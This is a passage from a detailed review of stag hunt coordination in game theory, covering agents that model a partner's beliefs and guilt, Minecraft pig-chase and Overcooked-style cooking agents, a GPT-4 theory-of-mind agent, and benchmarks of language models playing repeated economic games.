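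The researchers tested the agents in three environments, beginning with matrix games. One game had θ set to 200 and payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0, which leave the threshold at 2/3. With guilt weighted this heavily, hare stops being an equilibrium once Ben expects a payoff above 20.1, barely more than the 20 each player gets when both hunt hare. Agents that never updated their first-order beliefs cooperated less than the full agents, especially when both players started out unlikely to cooperate.

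Another matrix experiment, with randomly matched groups, removed the agents' guilt but kept their beliefs. As the groups got larger, agents without guilt took much longer to settle on cooperation than agents with both, and had earned less per round by the end of 5,000 rounds. A single agent with both also raised the payoffs of a small group whose other members followed a simple rule of becoming more likely to hunt stag after a round in which they and their partner had made the same choice.

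The second environment was a four-by-four grid with the 4-3-2-0 payoffs. Selfish learners failed to cooperate whether they started near the hares or near the stag. Three other kinds of learner succeeded from both places: an inequality-averse agent that needed no beliefs about its partner, a guilt-averse agent that did not update its first-order belief, and the full agent. All three did about equally well from near the stag, but from near the hares the full agents learned fastest and the inequality-averse agents slowest.

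On the grid, preferences that included guilt made cooperation possible, and more accurate beliefs made it quicker. Nobody tested agents on the grid that had the beliefs but no guilt, so the comparison does not show how much cooperation the beliefs alone would have produced.

The third environment, Island, has a dangerous beast worth 300 points and treasures worth 10 each. Agents that attack the beast together kill it faster and are less likely to be killed. Adding both beliefs and guilt to an existing exploration method helped two agents learn joint attacks sooner and improved a four-agent team's performance. The researchers added the two together, so the improvement could have come from either.

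Observers of a hunt have to work out from the players' moves whether each is cooperating. In all three environments, the agents learned from the program after every game whether each player had followed a cooperative policy. On the grid, this depended on which prey each player had caught, and on Island, on whether each had attacked the beast at least once. The agents still had to work out what a partner expected.

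### Caring about those who would do the same

Guilt depends on what a partner expects, but not on whether the partner deserves any consideration. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, whose concern for another player depends on what it infers about that player's preferences. With one partner, its utility is

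own payoff + w × partner's payoff,

where w is the probability that the partner has this same utility function. The agent is selfish towards a partner it is sure is selfish, and gives equal weight to the payoffs of a partner it is sure is another Reciprocator.

In the 4-3-2-0 game, this rule gives a threshold of 2/3 when w is 0, 1/3 when w is 0.5 and 1/6 when w is 1. The agent's belief therefore affects its choice in two ways. The agent uses it to judge how likely the partner is to come, and it also determines how much the agent minds leaving the partner alone.

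The agent has to infer its partner's type from the partner's actions, and a refusal to cooperate is hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, players take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other player gets 3. An altruist always gives, a selfish player never does, and a Reciprocator gives if 3w > 1, or w > 1/3.

Suppose Ben is a Reciprocator. As in the paper, he starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ann is one too, and 0.25 for each of the other two types. To keep the sums simple, assume each player makes the unintended choice 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how Ben's beliefs change when Ann keeps her point.

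| Ben's belief that Ann is | At the start | If she keeps on the first turn | If she keeps after Ben has kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| selfish | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| an altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A Reciprocator would normally give on the first turn, so Ann's refusal suggests that she is selfish. But if Ben kept his own point first, Ann now has good reason to think that he is selfish. A Reciprocator in her position would refuse, just as a selfish player would. Ben becomes more confident that she is a Reciprocator, and he gives on his next turn.

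To draw this distinction, Ben needs a belief about what Ann believes about him. Without one, he would interpret both refusals as shown in the middle column. If he had kept his point by accident, Ann would refuse in return and Ben would conclude that she was selfish. The two might then never cooperate, even though both wanted to.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use common knowledge to avoid an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Ben assumes that Ann believes whatever an outsider would believe after seeing only the events that Ben and Ann both saw. Ann assumes the same about Ben, so a single set of shared beliefs replaces the series. This works as long as they both saw the same events.

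The researchers simulated populations of ten in which successful types spread. Costs, benefits and options varied between interactions, so no player could rely on a rule such as copying the other's last move. With an error rate of 2.5 per cent, Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. In nine-round games, they outcompeted selfish players at error rates below 30 per cent. They also did well when pairs met only once but could watch others interact. Misperceptions did more damage in that setting because they left players with different evidence that the players believed they shared. Selfish players won when players misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of what they saw.

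In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Reciprocators outcompeted well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat under most conditions. The older cooperative strategies broke down when errors exceeded 10 per cent, while Reciprocators survived at two to three times that rate. These simulations are good evidence that inferring preferences can benefit an agent, but the Reciprocators' list of possible types included every type in the population, an advantage they might not have elsewhere.

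A partner's type would probably be harder to infer in a stag hunt than in the giving game, where only a player who cares about the other has a reason to give. Even a selfish player will hunt stag if they expect their partner to do the same, so the choice to hunt stag provides little evidence of what a player cares about.

A Reciprocator also takes longer to distinguish an altruist from another Reciprocator than to recognise a selfish player, because altruists and Reciprocators both start out cooperating. It learns faster when it can watch them deal with others, since an altruist keeps giving to players everyone knows to be selfish. Yoshida and colleagues' two kinds of hunter are similarly hard to tell apart, and it also helps to see how they treat a partner who won't cooperate.

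### Holding the belief fixed

Another way to separate preferences from beliefs is to tell players how likely the partner is to hunt stag. For example, the partner could be a computer that hunts stag with probability one half and whose points go to a third person. In the 4-3-2-0 game, a selfish player who maximises expected payoff should hunt hare, because stag is the better choice only if the partner's probability of hunting stag is above 2/3. For a player who cares equally about the third person, the threshold is 1/6, so that player should hunt stag. If the computer's points then go to nobody, the prosocial player should switch to hare, while the selfish player has no reason to change. Without such a control, a high rate of stag hunting, including a language model's, could come from confidence in the partner or concern for it.

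Animals may also coordinate because they tolerate each other's company. In *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, Baruah, Call and Seed (2026) gave two groups of capuchins at Edinburgh Zoo a "stag" box and four "hare" boxes. The stag box released high-value food when two monkeys pressed levers at opposite ends, while a monkey could operate a hare box alone for less attractive food. Over six one-hour sessions, one group of 22 monkeys cooperated 306 times and the other group, of 18, cooperated 54 times. Pairs that had fed close together in an earlier test were more likely to cooperate, but spending more time near each other in daily life did not reliably predict cooperation. In the more cooperative group, monkeys pressed the stag lever more when a partner was present (an estimated 3.3 presses per session, against 2.4 when alone) and the hare levers less. This suggests some sensitivity to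 the partner, but the other group showed no such difference overall. Baruah and colleagues interpret the results as successful coordination under permissive social conditions, which does not prove that the monkeys understood a partner's role. They recommend tasks in which a monkey has to wait for its partner before acting.

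## Agents that infer a partner's plan and act on it

An agent that infers its partner's plan well should score higher than the same agent without that ability. Researchers can test this by removing the part of the agent that models the partner, leaving the rest unchanged, and comparing the scores. If the score falls a lot, the agent's success depended on inference. If it barely falls, the agent may have inferred badly, or good inference may have made little difference in that game. Three systems allow some version of this test: HogRider, which chases a pig in Minecraft; Bayesian Delegation, which performs cooking tasks; and Hypothetical Minds, which uses a language model to play several games.

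### A stag hunt in Minecraft

In 2017, Microsoft ran a contest on Project Malmo, an AI research tool built on the video game Minecraft. Student teams each wrote an agent for a game called Pig Chase. The game's instructions, *Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*, name the maze hunt of Yoshida and colleagues as its inspiration. Two agents and a pig move around a small pen. If the agents trap the pig, they get 25 points. An agent can instead give up and leave through one of two exits for 5 points. Agents lose a point for every step, and a round lasts at most 25 steps.

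*HogRider* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which presents the agent of that name, describes the game in more detail. The players take turns, and each gets the full 25 points for a catch. The round ends as soon as one player leaves, and only that player gets the 5 points. Catching the pig usually takes two players, but one can trap it alone if it walks into an exit.

Without the cost of steps, R is 25 and S is 0. A player who reaches the exit first earns 5 whatever the partner does, so T and P are both 5. The belief threshold is therefore 5 / (20 + 5), or 0.2.

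Step costs raise the threshold. Suppose a player can leave in three steps for a total of 2 points, or catch the pig with a helpful partner in ten steps for a total of 15. With an unhelpful partner, the player chases for ten steps, gives up and walks three steps to an exit, ending with −8. The threshold is then 10 / (13 + 10), or 0.43. If the player never gives up and ends with −25, the threshold is 0.68.

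Microsoft supplied the partner, which was Focused in 75 per cent of rounds and Random in the rest, and kept the same type for the whole round. A Focused partner took the shortest path to the pig. A Random partner stepped forward, turned left or turned right with equal probability. Neither type ever decided to go for the exit, so the agent had to recognise a partner that was no help, but not one that preferred the smaller prize. It also never had to consider what the partner expected of it.

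With this mix of partners, an agent should start by chasing the pig, because 0.75 is above all three thresholds. Inferring the partner's type helps only in deciding when to stop. If we again ignore step costs, and assume that the pair always catches the pig when the partner is Focused and never when it is Random, an agent that always chases averages 0.75 × 25, or 18.75 points. An agent that knows its partner's type from the start also gets 5 points in each Random round, which raises its average to 20, a gain of only 1.25 points, or about 7 per cent. In the example with ten-step chases, knowing the type adds 2.5 points to an average of 9.25.

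The same calculation works for any stag hunt. If a share q of the partners hunt stag, knowing each partner's type adds (1 − q)(P − S) when q is above the belief threshold and q(R − T) when it is below. The gain is largest when q equals the threshold. If only 20 per cent of Microsoft's partners had been Focused, an agent that always chased and one that always left would both have averaged 5 points, while an agent that knew each partner's type would have averaged 9. The effect of removing an agent's partner model therefore depends heavily on which partners the experimenter chooses.

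### How HogRider judged its partner

HogRider starts each round with a 0.25 probability that its partner is Random and updates it after each of the partner's moves. Xiong and colleagues discovered late in their work that the Minecraft software misreported about a quarter of the moves. Suppose the pig is straight ahead of the partner, so a Focused partner would certainly step forward, but the software reports a left turn. Ordinary Bayes' rule would then reduce the probability that the partner is Focused to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

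Xiong and colleagues therefore allowed for errors when calculating how likely each type was to produce the reported move:

(1 − error rate) × P(move | type) + error rate × P(move | error).

Suppose a false report is equally likely to show any of the three moves. The reported left turn has a probability of 0.33 if the partner is Random and 0.08 if it is Focused, so the probability of a Random partner rises from 0.25 to 0.57. A second correction lets a single move at most double or halve a probability, and it shrinks smaller changes too. With both corrections, the probability of a Random partner rises only to 0.46.

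HogRider chooses its moves using two tables of values, one for each partner type. Xiong and colleagues filled them in by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow each action. The agent can chase the pig or head for an exit, and can wait a few seconds before doing either in case the pig moves somewhere easier to catch. The tables group situations by whether the pig can be caught and by how many agents, each agent's distance to the pig, HogRider's distance to the nearest exit, and the number of steps taken. This reduces the number of situations from about four million to 60,000. Because each round took several seconds, the team started the tables with estimates from a hand-written decision tree and improved them over about 3,000 rounds.

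The team tried three ways of combining the belief with the tables. HogRider scored 2.752 points per step when it compared the probability of a Random partner with a cut-off and then used one table as if the type were certain. It scored 2.527 when it averaged the two tables, weighted by its belief, and 2.478 when it picked a table at random with probabilities set by its belief. If the probabilities and table values were accurate, averaging should usually do at least as well as treating one type as certain. Averaging may have done worse because HogRider's probabilities, which are deliberately distorted by a limit on each update, were good enough to pick out the right type but too distorted to use as weights.

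### What HogRider gained from its partner model

Better updating improved both HogRider's judgments and its score.

| How HogRider updated its belief | Partners identified correctly | Points per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes' rule | 67% | 2.456 |
| Allowing for false reports | 75% | 2.505 |
| Also limiting each change | 94% | 2.752 |

An agent that always guessed "Focused" would be right 75 per cent of the time, and ordinary Bayes' rule did worse. It identified about 96 per cent of Random partners but only 58 per cent of Focused ones, because false reports made them look random.

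HogRider's final version scored 12 per cent more than the version with ordinary Bayes' rule. The weaker version still scored slightly more than the runner-up in Xiong and colleagues' table, The Danish Puppeteers (2.435), and clearly more than ten PhD students who played the game (an average of 2.149). HogRider would therefore have come first without reliable inference about its partner. Starting from the decision tree raised its score with Focused partners by 10.9 per cent, about as much as better inference added overall.

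None of these comparisons removes the partner model completely. Xiong and colleagues originally planned to use Q-learning without distinguishing partner types. They say it worked poorly but give no score. A cleaner test would change HogRider only by making it always assume a Focused partner. That agent might still do fairly well, because its table includes the partner's distance from the pig, and an agent can give up on a partner who stays far away without inferring the partner's type. The simulated player in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) has a rule of this kind. It goes after the pig if its partner is getting closer to the pig, and otherwise checks once more before leaving.

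Scoring agents by points per step also affects the comparison, because it favours short rounds. A catch on the tenth step earns 15 points and leaving on the second step earns only 3, but both work out to 1.5 points per step. An agent could therefore raise its points per step by leaving when, according to the belief threshold, it should chase.

HogRider's win only partly reflects how well it played, because the rules in Microsoft's *Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* gave equal weight to originality, game score, code quality and public votes. More than 80 teams from 26 countries entered, and HogRider took first place for one of the two prizes, a research grant. Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche (2017) announced the results for Microsoft in *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*. They write that no approach was clearly superior and that many scored about the same,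 which is hard to reconcile with Xiong and colleagues' table, where the top five scores range from 2.752 down to 0.591.

Microsoft's researchers kept the pig chase for a follow-up contest. *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (2019) describes a version called Mob Chase, in which two or more agents try to corner an animal or leave the pen. In the payoff table that Hofmann (2018) presented in *MARLO AI summer school*, a joint catch is worth 5 to each player, leaving is worth 1 and chasing alone is worth 0. The belief threshold is therefore 1 / (4 + 1), again 0.2. Hofmann also proposed making players uncertain about the rewards, so that agents would have to generalise. If that uncertainty moved the threshold, a fixed rule for when to leave would no longer be enough.

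### Cooks who work out who is doing what

HogRider only had to choose between two descriptions of its partner. In a kitchen, a partner might be doing any of several tasks, and the possible tasks change as the meal progresses. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for this problem called Bayesian Delegation. The kitchens are small grids inspired by Overcooked, with counters, knives, plates, tomatoes and lettuces. Two or three cooks have up to 100 time steps to prepare and deliver a dish, and they cannot communicate.

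A recipe consists of sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato or putting it on a plate. Some must come before others, but the order is otherwise flexible. Once the cooks have chopped the lettuce and tomato for a salad, for example, they can combine them before plating or plate either one first. The cooks have to agree on an order by watching each other. They also have to decide whether to split up or work on the same sub-task, and avoid getting in each other's way.

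Each cook keeps a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to sub-tasks. Suppose Ann and Ben have to chop a tomato and a lettuce. There are four allocations: Ann takes the tomato and Ben the lettuce, Ann takes the lettuce and Ben the tomato, both take the tomato, or both take the lettuce. Each allocation starts with a probability of 0.25, and a cook steps towards its assigned ingredient with probability 0.6 and towards the other with probability 0.2. If Ann then steps towards the tomato and Ben towards the lettuce, the probability that Ann is taking the tomato and Ben the lettuce rises to 0.56. The probability of the reverse falls to 0.06, and the two allocations in which they share an ingredient fall to 0.19 each.

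The actual algorithm computes the probabilities of the moves by inverse planning, and it starts with unequal priors over the allocations. An allocation's prior is higher if the cooks could finish its sub-tasks sooner, and zero if any of its sub-tasks cannot start yet. The cooks reset these priors whenever they finish a sub-task or a new one becomes possible.

Ann includes herself in the allocations and updates her belief about her own job the same way she updates her belief about Ben's. She uses only what an outsider could see and ignores what she privately intended a moment ago. Ben does the same, so the two usually reach similar beliefs without having to reason about what the other thinks. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Reciprocators use a similar method to avoid the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

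Ann then acts on the most probable allocation. If it gives her and Ben different sub-tasks, she predicts how Ben would carry out his if nobody else moved, and plans her own best route around him. If it gives them the same sub-task, she uses the joint planning method that Shum and colleagues used to model teams of hunters. Joint planning lets the cooks discover, for example, that one can leave a tomato on the counter for the other to chop.

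### Why the kitchen does not test trust

All the cooks receive the same reward. Ann may be unsure which job Ben is doing, but she has no reason to doubt that he wants the meal finished. Unlike a stag hunter, he cannot abandon her for a smaller prize of his own.

Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between two equally good orders for the salad, and both get 1 if they choose the same order and 0 if they do not. Ann's belief threshold for either order is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, so she should choose the order that Ben is more likely to choose. Acting on the most probable allocation therefore does no harm here, but it can mislead a stag hunter whose threshold is above one half.

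The kitchen is a good test of whether an agent can infer what its partner is doing and adapt to it. Success there does not show that the agent can judge whether a partner is reliable enough to justify a risk.

### Taking away parts of the cook

Wu and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four agents that lack some part of it:

- Uniform Priors starts with equal probabilities for all possible allocations, but updates them normally.
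- Fixed Beliefs starts with the better priors, but does not update them when others move.
- Divide and Conquer updates its beliefs, but never considers two cooks sharing a sub-task.
- Greedy takes whichever sub-task it can finish fastest and ignores everyone else.

The researchers tested the agents on three recipes in three kitchens, first in teams of identical agents and then in mixed pairs that had never worked together. The mixed-pair averages come from an earlier version of the study, *Too many cooks* (2020). The table gives the average number of time steps, so lower is better.

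| Agent | Two identical cooks | Three identical cooks | Paired with a different agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

Greedy, the only agent with no partner model, took twice as long as Bayesian Delegation in pairs. Divide and Conquer was just as slow, even though it infers what its partner is doing. Neither Greedy nor Divide and Conquer can plan a shared sub-task, and both fail in a kitchen where a counter divides the room and the cooks have to pass ingredients over it. Most of Greedy's extra time probably comes from this inability rather than from the missing inference.

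Fixed Beliefs is a better comparison because it differs from Bayesian Delegation only in that it does not learn from the other cooks' moves. It took 6 per cent longer in pairs, a gap only slightly larger than its standard error, and 20 per cent longer in teams of three. Replacing the priors with equal probabilities had a much larger effect, adding 15 steps for pairs. In these kitchens, a cook who knows which jobs can be finished soonest can often guess, without watching, what another sensible cook will do.

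Watching the partner is essential in some cases, which the averages don't show. If the counter divides the room and the dish is a salad, neither cook can make it alone and both must settle on the same order. Agents that do not learn succeed only if they happen to pick the same one. They also tend to get stuck when the cooks hold two things that belong together, such as a plate and a lettuce, and neither puts theirs down. A cook with Bayesian Delegation can break the deadlock by yielding to the other.

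### Unfamiliar cooks and human judges

With unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation took the fewest steps on average, but it beat Uniform Priors by only 0.6 steps, less than the standard error of either average. It beat Fixed Beliefs by 1.8 steps, or about 4 per cent. The gap with Fixed Beliefs depended on the partner. With a Greedy partner, Bayesian Delegation averaged 58.9 steps and Fixed Beliefs 63.3, while with a Divide and Conquer partner they were 1.3 steps apart. This makes sense, because a good prior about how cooks divide the work is less reliable when the partner ignores everyone else.

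A good partner also made up for some of the other agent's weaknesses. In the 2020 results, two Uniform Priors cooks took 49.8 steps, but a Uniform Priors cook took 36.6 when paired with Bayesian Delegation and 38.0 when paired with Fixed Beliefs. Fixed Beliefs cannot adapt, so a partner that behaves predictably may help as much as one that learns.

All of these partners were variants of the same design, and they were new to each other only in that they had not cooked together before. A person might be a more difficult partner, but no people cooked with the agents. Wu and colleagues had 60 people watch six short scenes of two cooks and rate how likely each allocation was as the scenes went on, with each person making 51 judgments. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs matched the average ratings more closely than the other four agents' beliefs did. In some ambiguous scenes, its initial guess differed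 from people's but its final guess agreed with theirs.

The researchers fitted one parameter, β in the noisy choice rule, to the ratings. The other agents' poorer fit suggests that people use both priors and updating to interpret such scenes. As with the nine hunts, though, the judges were observers, so their ratings show that the algorithm draws conclusions like a person's but don't show whether a person would find it a good partner.

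One weakness that would matter to a human partner is that when two cooks share a sub-task, neither can tell when its own part is finished. A cook that has passed the lettuce across the counter should move on to the next job, but the algorithm treats it as busy until the other cook has chopped the lettuce.

### Testing with partners an agent has never met

HogRider and the cooks were both given a list of possibilities in advance, but an agent that meets a stranger may not have one. Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing groups of artificial agents, creates this situation by pairing agents with ready-made programs, or bots, that they did not train with. The bots follow many different strategies, and the agent being tested does not know which one it is facing.

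The usual alternative, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, can give a misleadingly good score. The copies all learn the same habits, so an agent may succeed because its partner shares them rather than because it can adapt. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reinforcement learner this way on Melting Pot's cooking game. It learned to do half the work and rely on a partner for the rest, and it scored 244 with a skilled bot, 86 with a semi-skilled one and 0 with one that did not help.

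### Writing down a theory of the partner

Hypothetical Minds, an agent built by Cross and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-4 to describe its partner's strategy in ordinary sentences. The software turns what the agent can see into text and keeps a record of past encounters. From this record, the language model writes hypotheses such as "this player always chooses rock". It uses each of its best hypotheses to predict what the partner will do next, then makes a plan based on one of them and breaks the plan into small steps. A separate pathfinding program controls the agent's movement.

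Each hypothesis has a value, V, which rises when it predicts correctly and falls when it does not:

new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V),

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. If a hypothesis starts at 0, its value after one correct prediction is 0.3, then 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. The agent accepts a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7, which in this case takes four correct predictions in a row. A single mistake then takes it down to 0.23. Even a hypothesis with a nearly perfect record drops to about 0.4 after one mistake, so the agent quickly starts looking for a new explanation if the partner changes. Until it accepts a hypothesis, it plans on its latest one.

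V is related to probability but is not itself one. A hypothesis that is right 85 per cent of the time has an average V of 0.7. This standard is the same whatever the payoffs are, whereas a stag hunter's belief threshold depends on them. Hypothetical Minds would need to consider the payoffs when planning, because accepting a hypothesis shows only that its predictions have been good.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent with 30 sets of bots in four games. In Running With Scissors, two players collect resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, then face off, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A second version has eight players. The other two games are a cooking game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Melting Pot also includes a stag hunt, which they did not use.

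Hypothetical Minds had the highest score against all nine kinds of opponent in two-player Running With Scissors, and with all three kinds of partner in the kitchen. With eight players, it was best in six of eight cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, it beat the other language-model agents in five of ten cases, but OPRE, a reinforcement learner that chooses among high-level responses to other players, scored higher overall. This was probably partly because OPRE moved better. Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map to collect resources when there were some nearby, which lowered its score regardless of how well it understood its partner.

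### Removing the hypotheses

One of the comparison agents, PlanReAct, has the same language model, movement software and planning levels, but no module for modelling the partner. The table gives each agent's average score across all the bots in each game. The units differ between games.

| Game | Hypothetical Minds | Without the partner module |
|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 44.9 | 12.8 |
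| Running With Scissors, eight players | 14.3 | −2.2 |
| Cooking | 518 | 384 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 40.8 | 37.8 |

Without the module, the agent lost most of its score in Running With Scissors and about a quarter in the kitchen, but very little in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs partly explain this. In Running With Scissors, the right choice is different for every opponent, so an agent that can't predict its opponent has little basis for choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response both to a bot that always cooperates and to one that always defects, and the module made almost no difference with either (78.7 against 78.8, and 21.9 against 22.5). The module raised the score from 42.2 to 52.5 with a bot that copied the agent's last move, because cooperating raises the agent's score if it leads the partner to cooperate.

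Some bots require the agent to consider how its behaviour will affect the partner's. One opponent in Running With Scissors always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last choice. An agent that has just played rock should expect paper, play scissors, then expect rock, and so on. Hypothetical Minds scored 23.2 against this bot and 21.1 without the module, a difference well within the margin of error. Against a bot that always played rock, the scores were 50.5 and 15.6. The module helped more with recognising a fixed strategy than with the more demanding task of anticipating a bot that reacts to the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Hypothetical Minds did better with bots that defect until the agent punishes them. It defected at first, then cooperated once the partner stopped defecting.

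PlanReAct also uses less computation because it lacks the module. A full run of Running With Scissors cost about $10 with Hypothetical Minds and $4 without the module, so some of the improvement could come from the language model's extra reasoning. Cross and colleagues also tested agents with only part of the module removed. An agent that wrote hypotheses but never checked them against the opponent's behaviour did worse than one that checked them. Another version kept the checking and refining but dropped the instructions to reason about the opponent's strategy. It did well against opponents that adapted but struggled against fixed ones, for which it wrote long, unfocused plans. Both results suggest that the content of the hypotheses matters, as well as the amount of computation.

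The timing of the agent's rewards also supports this. Its reward was near zero or negative while it was gathering information, rose after it first wrote a good hypothesis, and stayed high once it had accepted one. GPT-4 did much better as the base model than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, and it sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, though not reliably. A newer model might need less help from the scoring system, so the benefit of the module could be smaller today. People had to write the rules of each game into the agent's instructions.

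The large gain in Running With Scissors would not carry over to a stag hunt. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that chooses at random averages 0, and one that always knows its opponent's choice wins the full 10 points each time. In the 4-3-2-0 stag hunt, if half of an agent's partners hunt stag and half hunt hare, it can average 2.5 without a partner model by always hunting hare, and knowing every partner's type would raise this only to 3.

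## Language models choosing between stag and hare

Hypothetical Minds combines its language model with software that keeps records, scores hypotheses and finds paths. A simpler test is to write the payoffs into a prompt and ask the model to choose stag or hare. If the players exchange no messages, the model can judge what its partner will do only from the payoffs and perhaps a record of earlier rounds.

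### Twenty-five models and two stag hunts

Affonso gave 25 language models 38 games, two of which are stag hunts. The standard version has payoffs of 4-3-2-0 and a belief threshold of 2/3, and the risky version has payoffs of 5-4-3-0 and a threshold of 3/4. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Each pair of players played ten rounds. The prompt described the payoffs in sentences, gave the number of rounds and listed all earlier choices and payoffs. Words such as "stag" or "cooperate" might have influenced the models, so the software labelled the two options with a random pair of letters, such as J and F, and shuffled their order in every round.

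Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five repetitions of each pairing. The other nine, which Affonso classes as frontier models, played only the fixed strategies, once each. In the stag hunts, the fixed strategies included one that always hunted stag, one that always hunted hare and one that alternated. These three make a good test of inference because no single choice is right against all of them.

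However, Affonso does not report how often each model hunted stag. The paper combines the stag hunts with four other games and gives each model a coordination rate, the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice. The rates range from 0.62 to 0.85. Two models that always hunted hare would have a rate of 1, the same as two that always hunted stag, though the stag hunters would earn twice as much in the 4-3-2-0 game. The rate also counts matches in matching pennies, one of the other four games, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

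The table shows how some simple players would do on average against the three fixed partners in the 4-3-2-0 game, if the alternating partner starts with stag.

| Player | Coordination rate | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always hunts stag | 50% | 2.0 |
| Always hunts hare | 50% | 2.5 |
| Starts with stag, then copies the partner's last choice | 67% | 2.5 |
| Predicts every choice and matches it | 100% | 3.0 |

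The coordination rate is the same for a player that always hunts stag and one that always hunts hare. The copier has a higher rate but earns no more than the hare hunter, because it is nearly always one step behind the alternating partner. The published range of 0.62 to 0.85 therefore doesn't show how often any model hunted stag. Affonso has published every choice, so other researchers could calculate this.

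### What a stag rate would mean

Those rates would still need to be interpreted carefully, because the belief threshold applies to how often a player expects its partner to hunt stag, not to how often the player does so itself. The two are the same only when a model plays a copy of itself and knows how often it hunts stag. Suppose such a model hunts stag 70 per cent of the time. In the 4-3-2-0 game, its best response to its copy is stag, with an expected 2.8 points against 2.7 for hare. In the 5-4-3-0 game, its best response is hare, with an expected 3.7 points against 3.5 for stag.

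The two games are too similar to be a strong test of whether a model responds to the threshold, because the 5-4-3-0 game only adds one point to every payoff except the lone stag hunter's. A player should switch from stag to hare only if it believes the chance that the other player will hunt stag is between 2/3 and 3/4. If it puts that chance at 0.7 and follows the noisy choice rule (β = 1), it would hunt stag 52 per cent of the time in the first game and 45 per cent in the second. A researcher would need about 700 independent choices in each game for a good chance of detecting that difference, far more than each frontier model made.

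Over ten rounds, the thresholds are exact only if the player's choices don't affect what the partner does later. If the partner begins with hare and then copies the player's last choice, always hunting stag in the 4-3-2-0 game earns 36 points, compared with 20 for always hunting hare. A model that expects the partner to copy it should therefore hunt stag in the first round, even if it is certain to be alone in that round. The ordinary threshold applies again in the last round because there are no later choices to influence.

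An average over all ten rounds hides these differences. The copier in the table hunts stag in every round with the partner that always hunts stag, but only once with the partner that always hunts hare. Across both partners, it hunts stag in 55 per cent of rounds, about as often as a player tossing a coin would.

### Convergence and divergence

Affonso's main conclusion is that the models score similarly on competition and coordination but differently on cooperation. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which includes games such as the Beauty Contest. Their scores on an index of competitiveness range only from 0.28 to 0.38.

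Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its rate better than its size or reasoning ability did, but rates also changed between generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, and rose from 8.3 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

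These cooperation rates come from ten games other than the stag hunt, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. A selfish player that defects in a prisoner's dilemma should still hunt stag if it is confident enough that its partner will too, so GPT-5 Nano's very low cooperation rate does not imply that it hunts hare.

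The study also leaves open whether models agree with one another about the stag hunt, because neither of its two relevant analyses gives a separate result for the game. In one, Affonso classes the stag hunt as a coordination game, and the models converge on those games. The other compares how the models divide their choices, and there Affonso puts the stag hunt in a "prosocial" group with the prisoner's dilemma, trust games and public goods games. The models differ more in this group than in competitive games.

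The last round would be especially informative. In the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10. Defecting at the end makes sense for a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, a player gains nothing by hunting hare when its partner is about to hunt stag again. If a model switched to hare in round 10 after nine successful hunts, it would probably be carrying over a habit from the prisoner's dilemma.

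### A comparison with people

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ten-round stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 1. The game's threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or 2/3, the same as in the 4-3-2-0 game. The model is prompted to act as a human playing another human and to maximise its own total earnings, but its partner is another language-model agent.

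The benchmark measures how close a player's earnings come to the maximum:

efficiency = (actual payoff − lowest possible payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

Two players who always hunt stag have an efficiency of 1, and two who always hunt hare have (5 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 0.44. Unlike the coordination rate, this measure distinguishes the two equilibria. But it is an odd measure of rationality, because two players who toss a coin in every round average 6 points and score 0.56, which is higher than the hare hunters' score even though each hare hunter is making the best response to the other.

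Almost all the models scored higher than people on a combined measure covering the stag hunt, an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's payoff. Zhou and colleagues think this is because models play more consistently. In the minimum-effort game, for example, they kept choosing values that led to high efficiency. But most of the models failed to establish a pattern in the battle of the sexes, where the best plan is to take turns.

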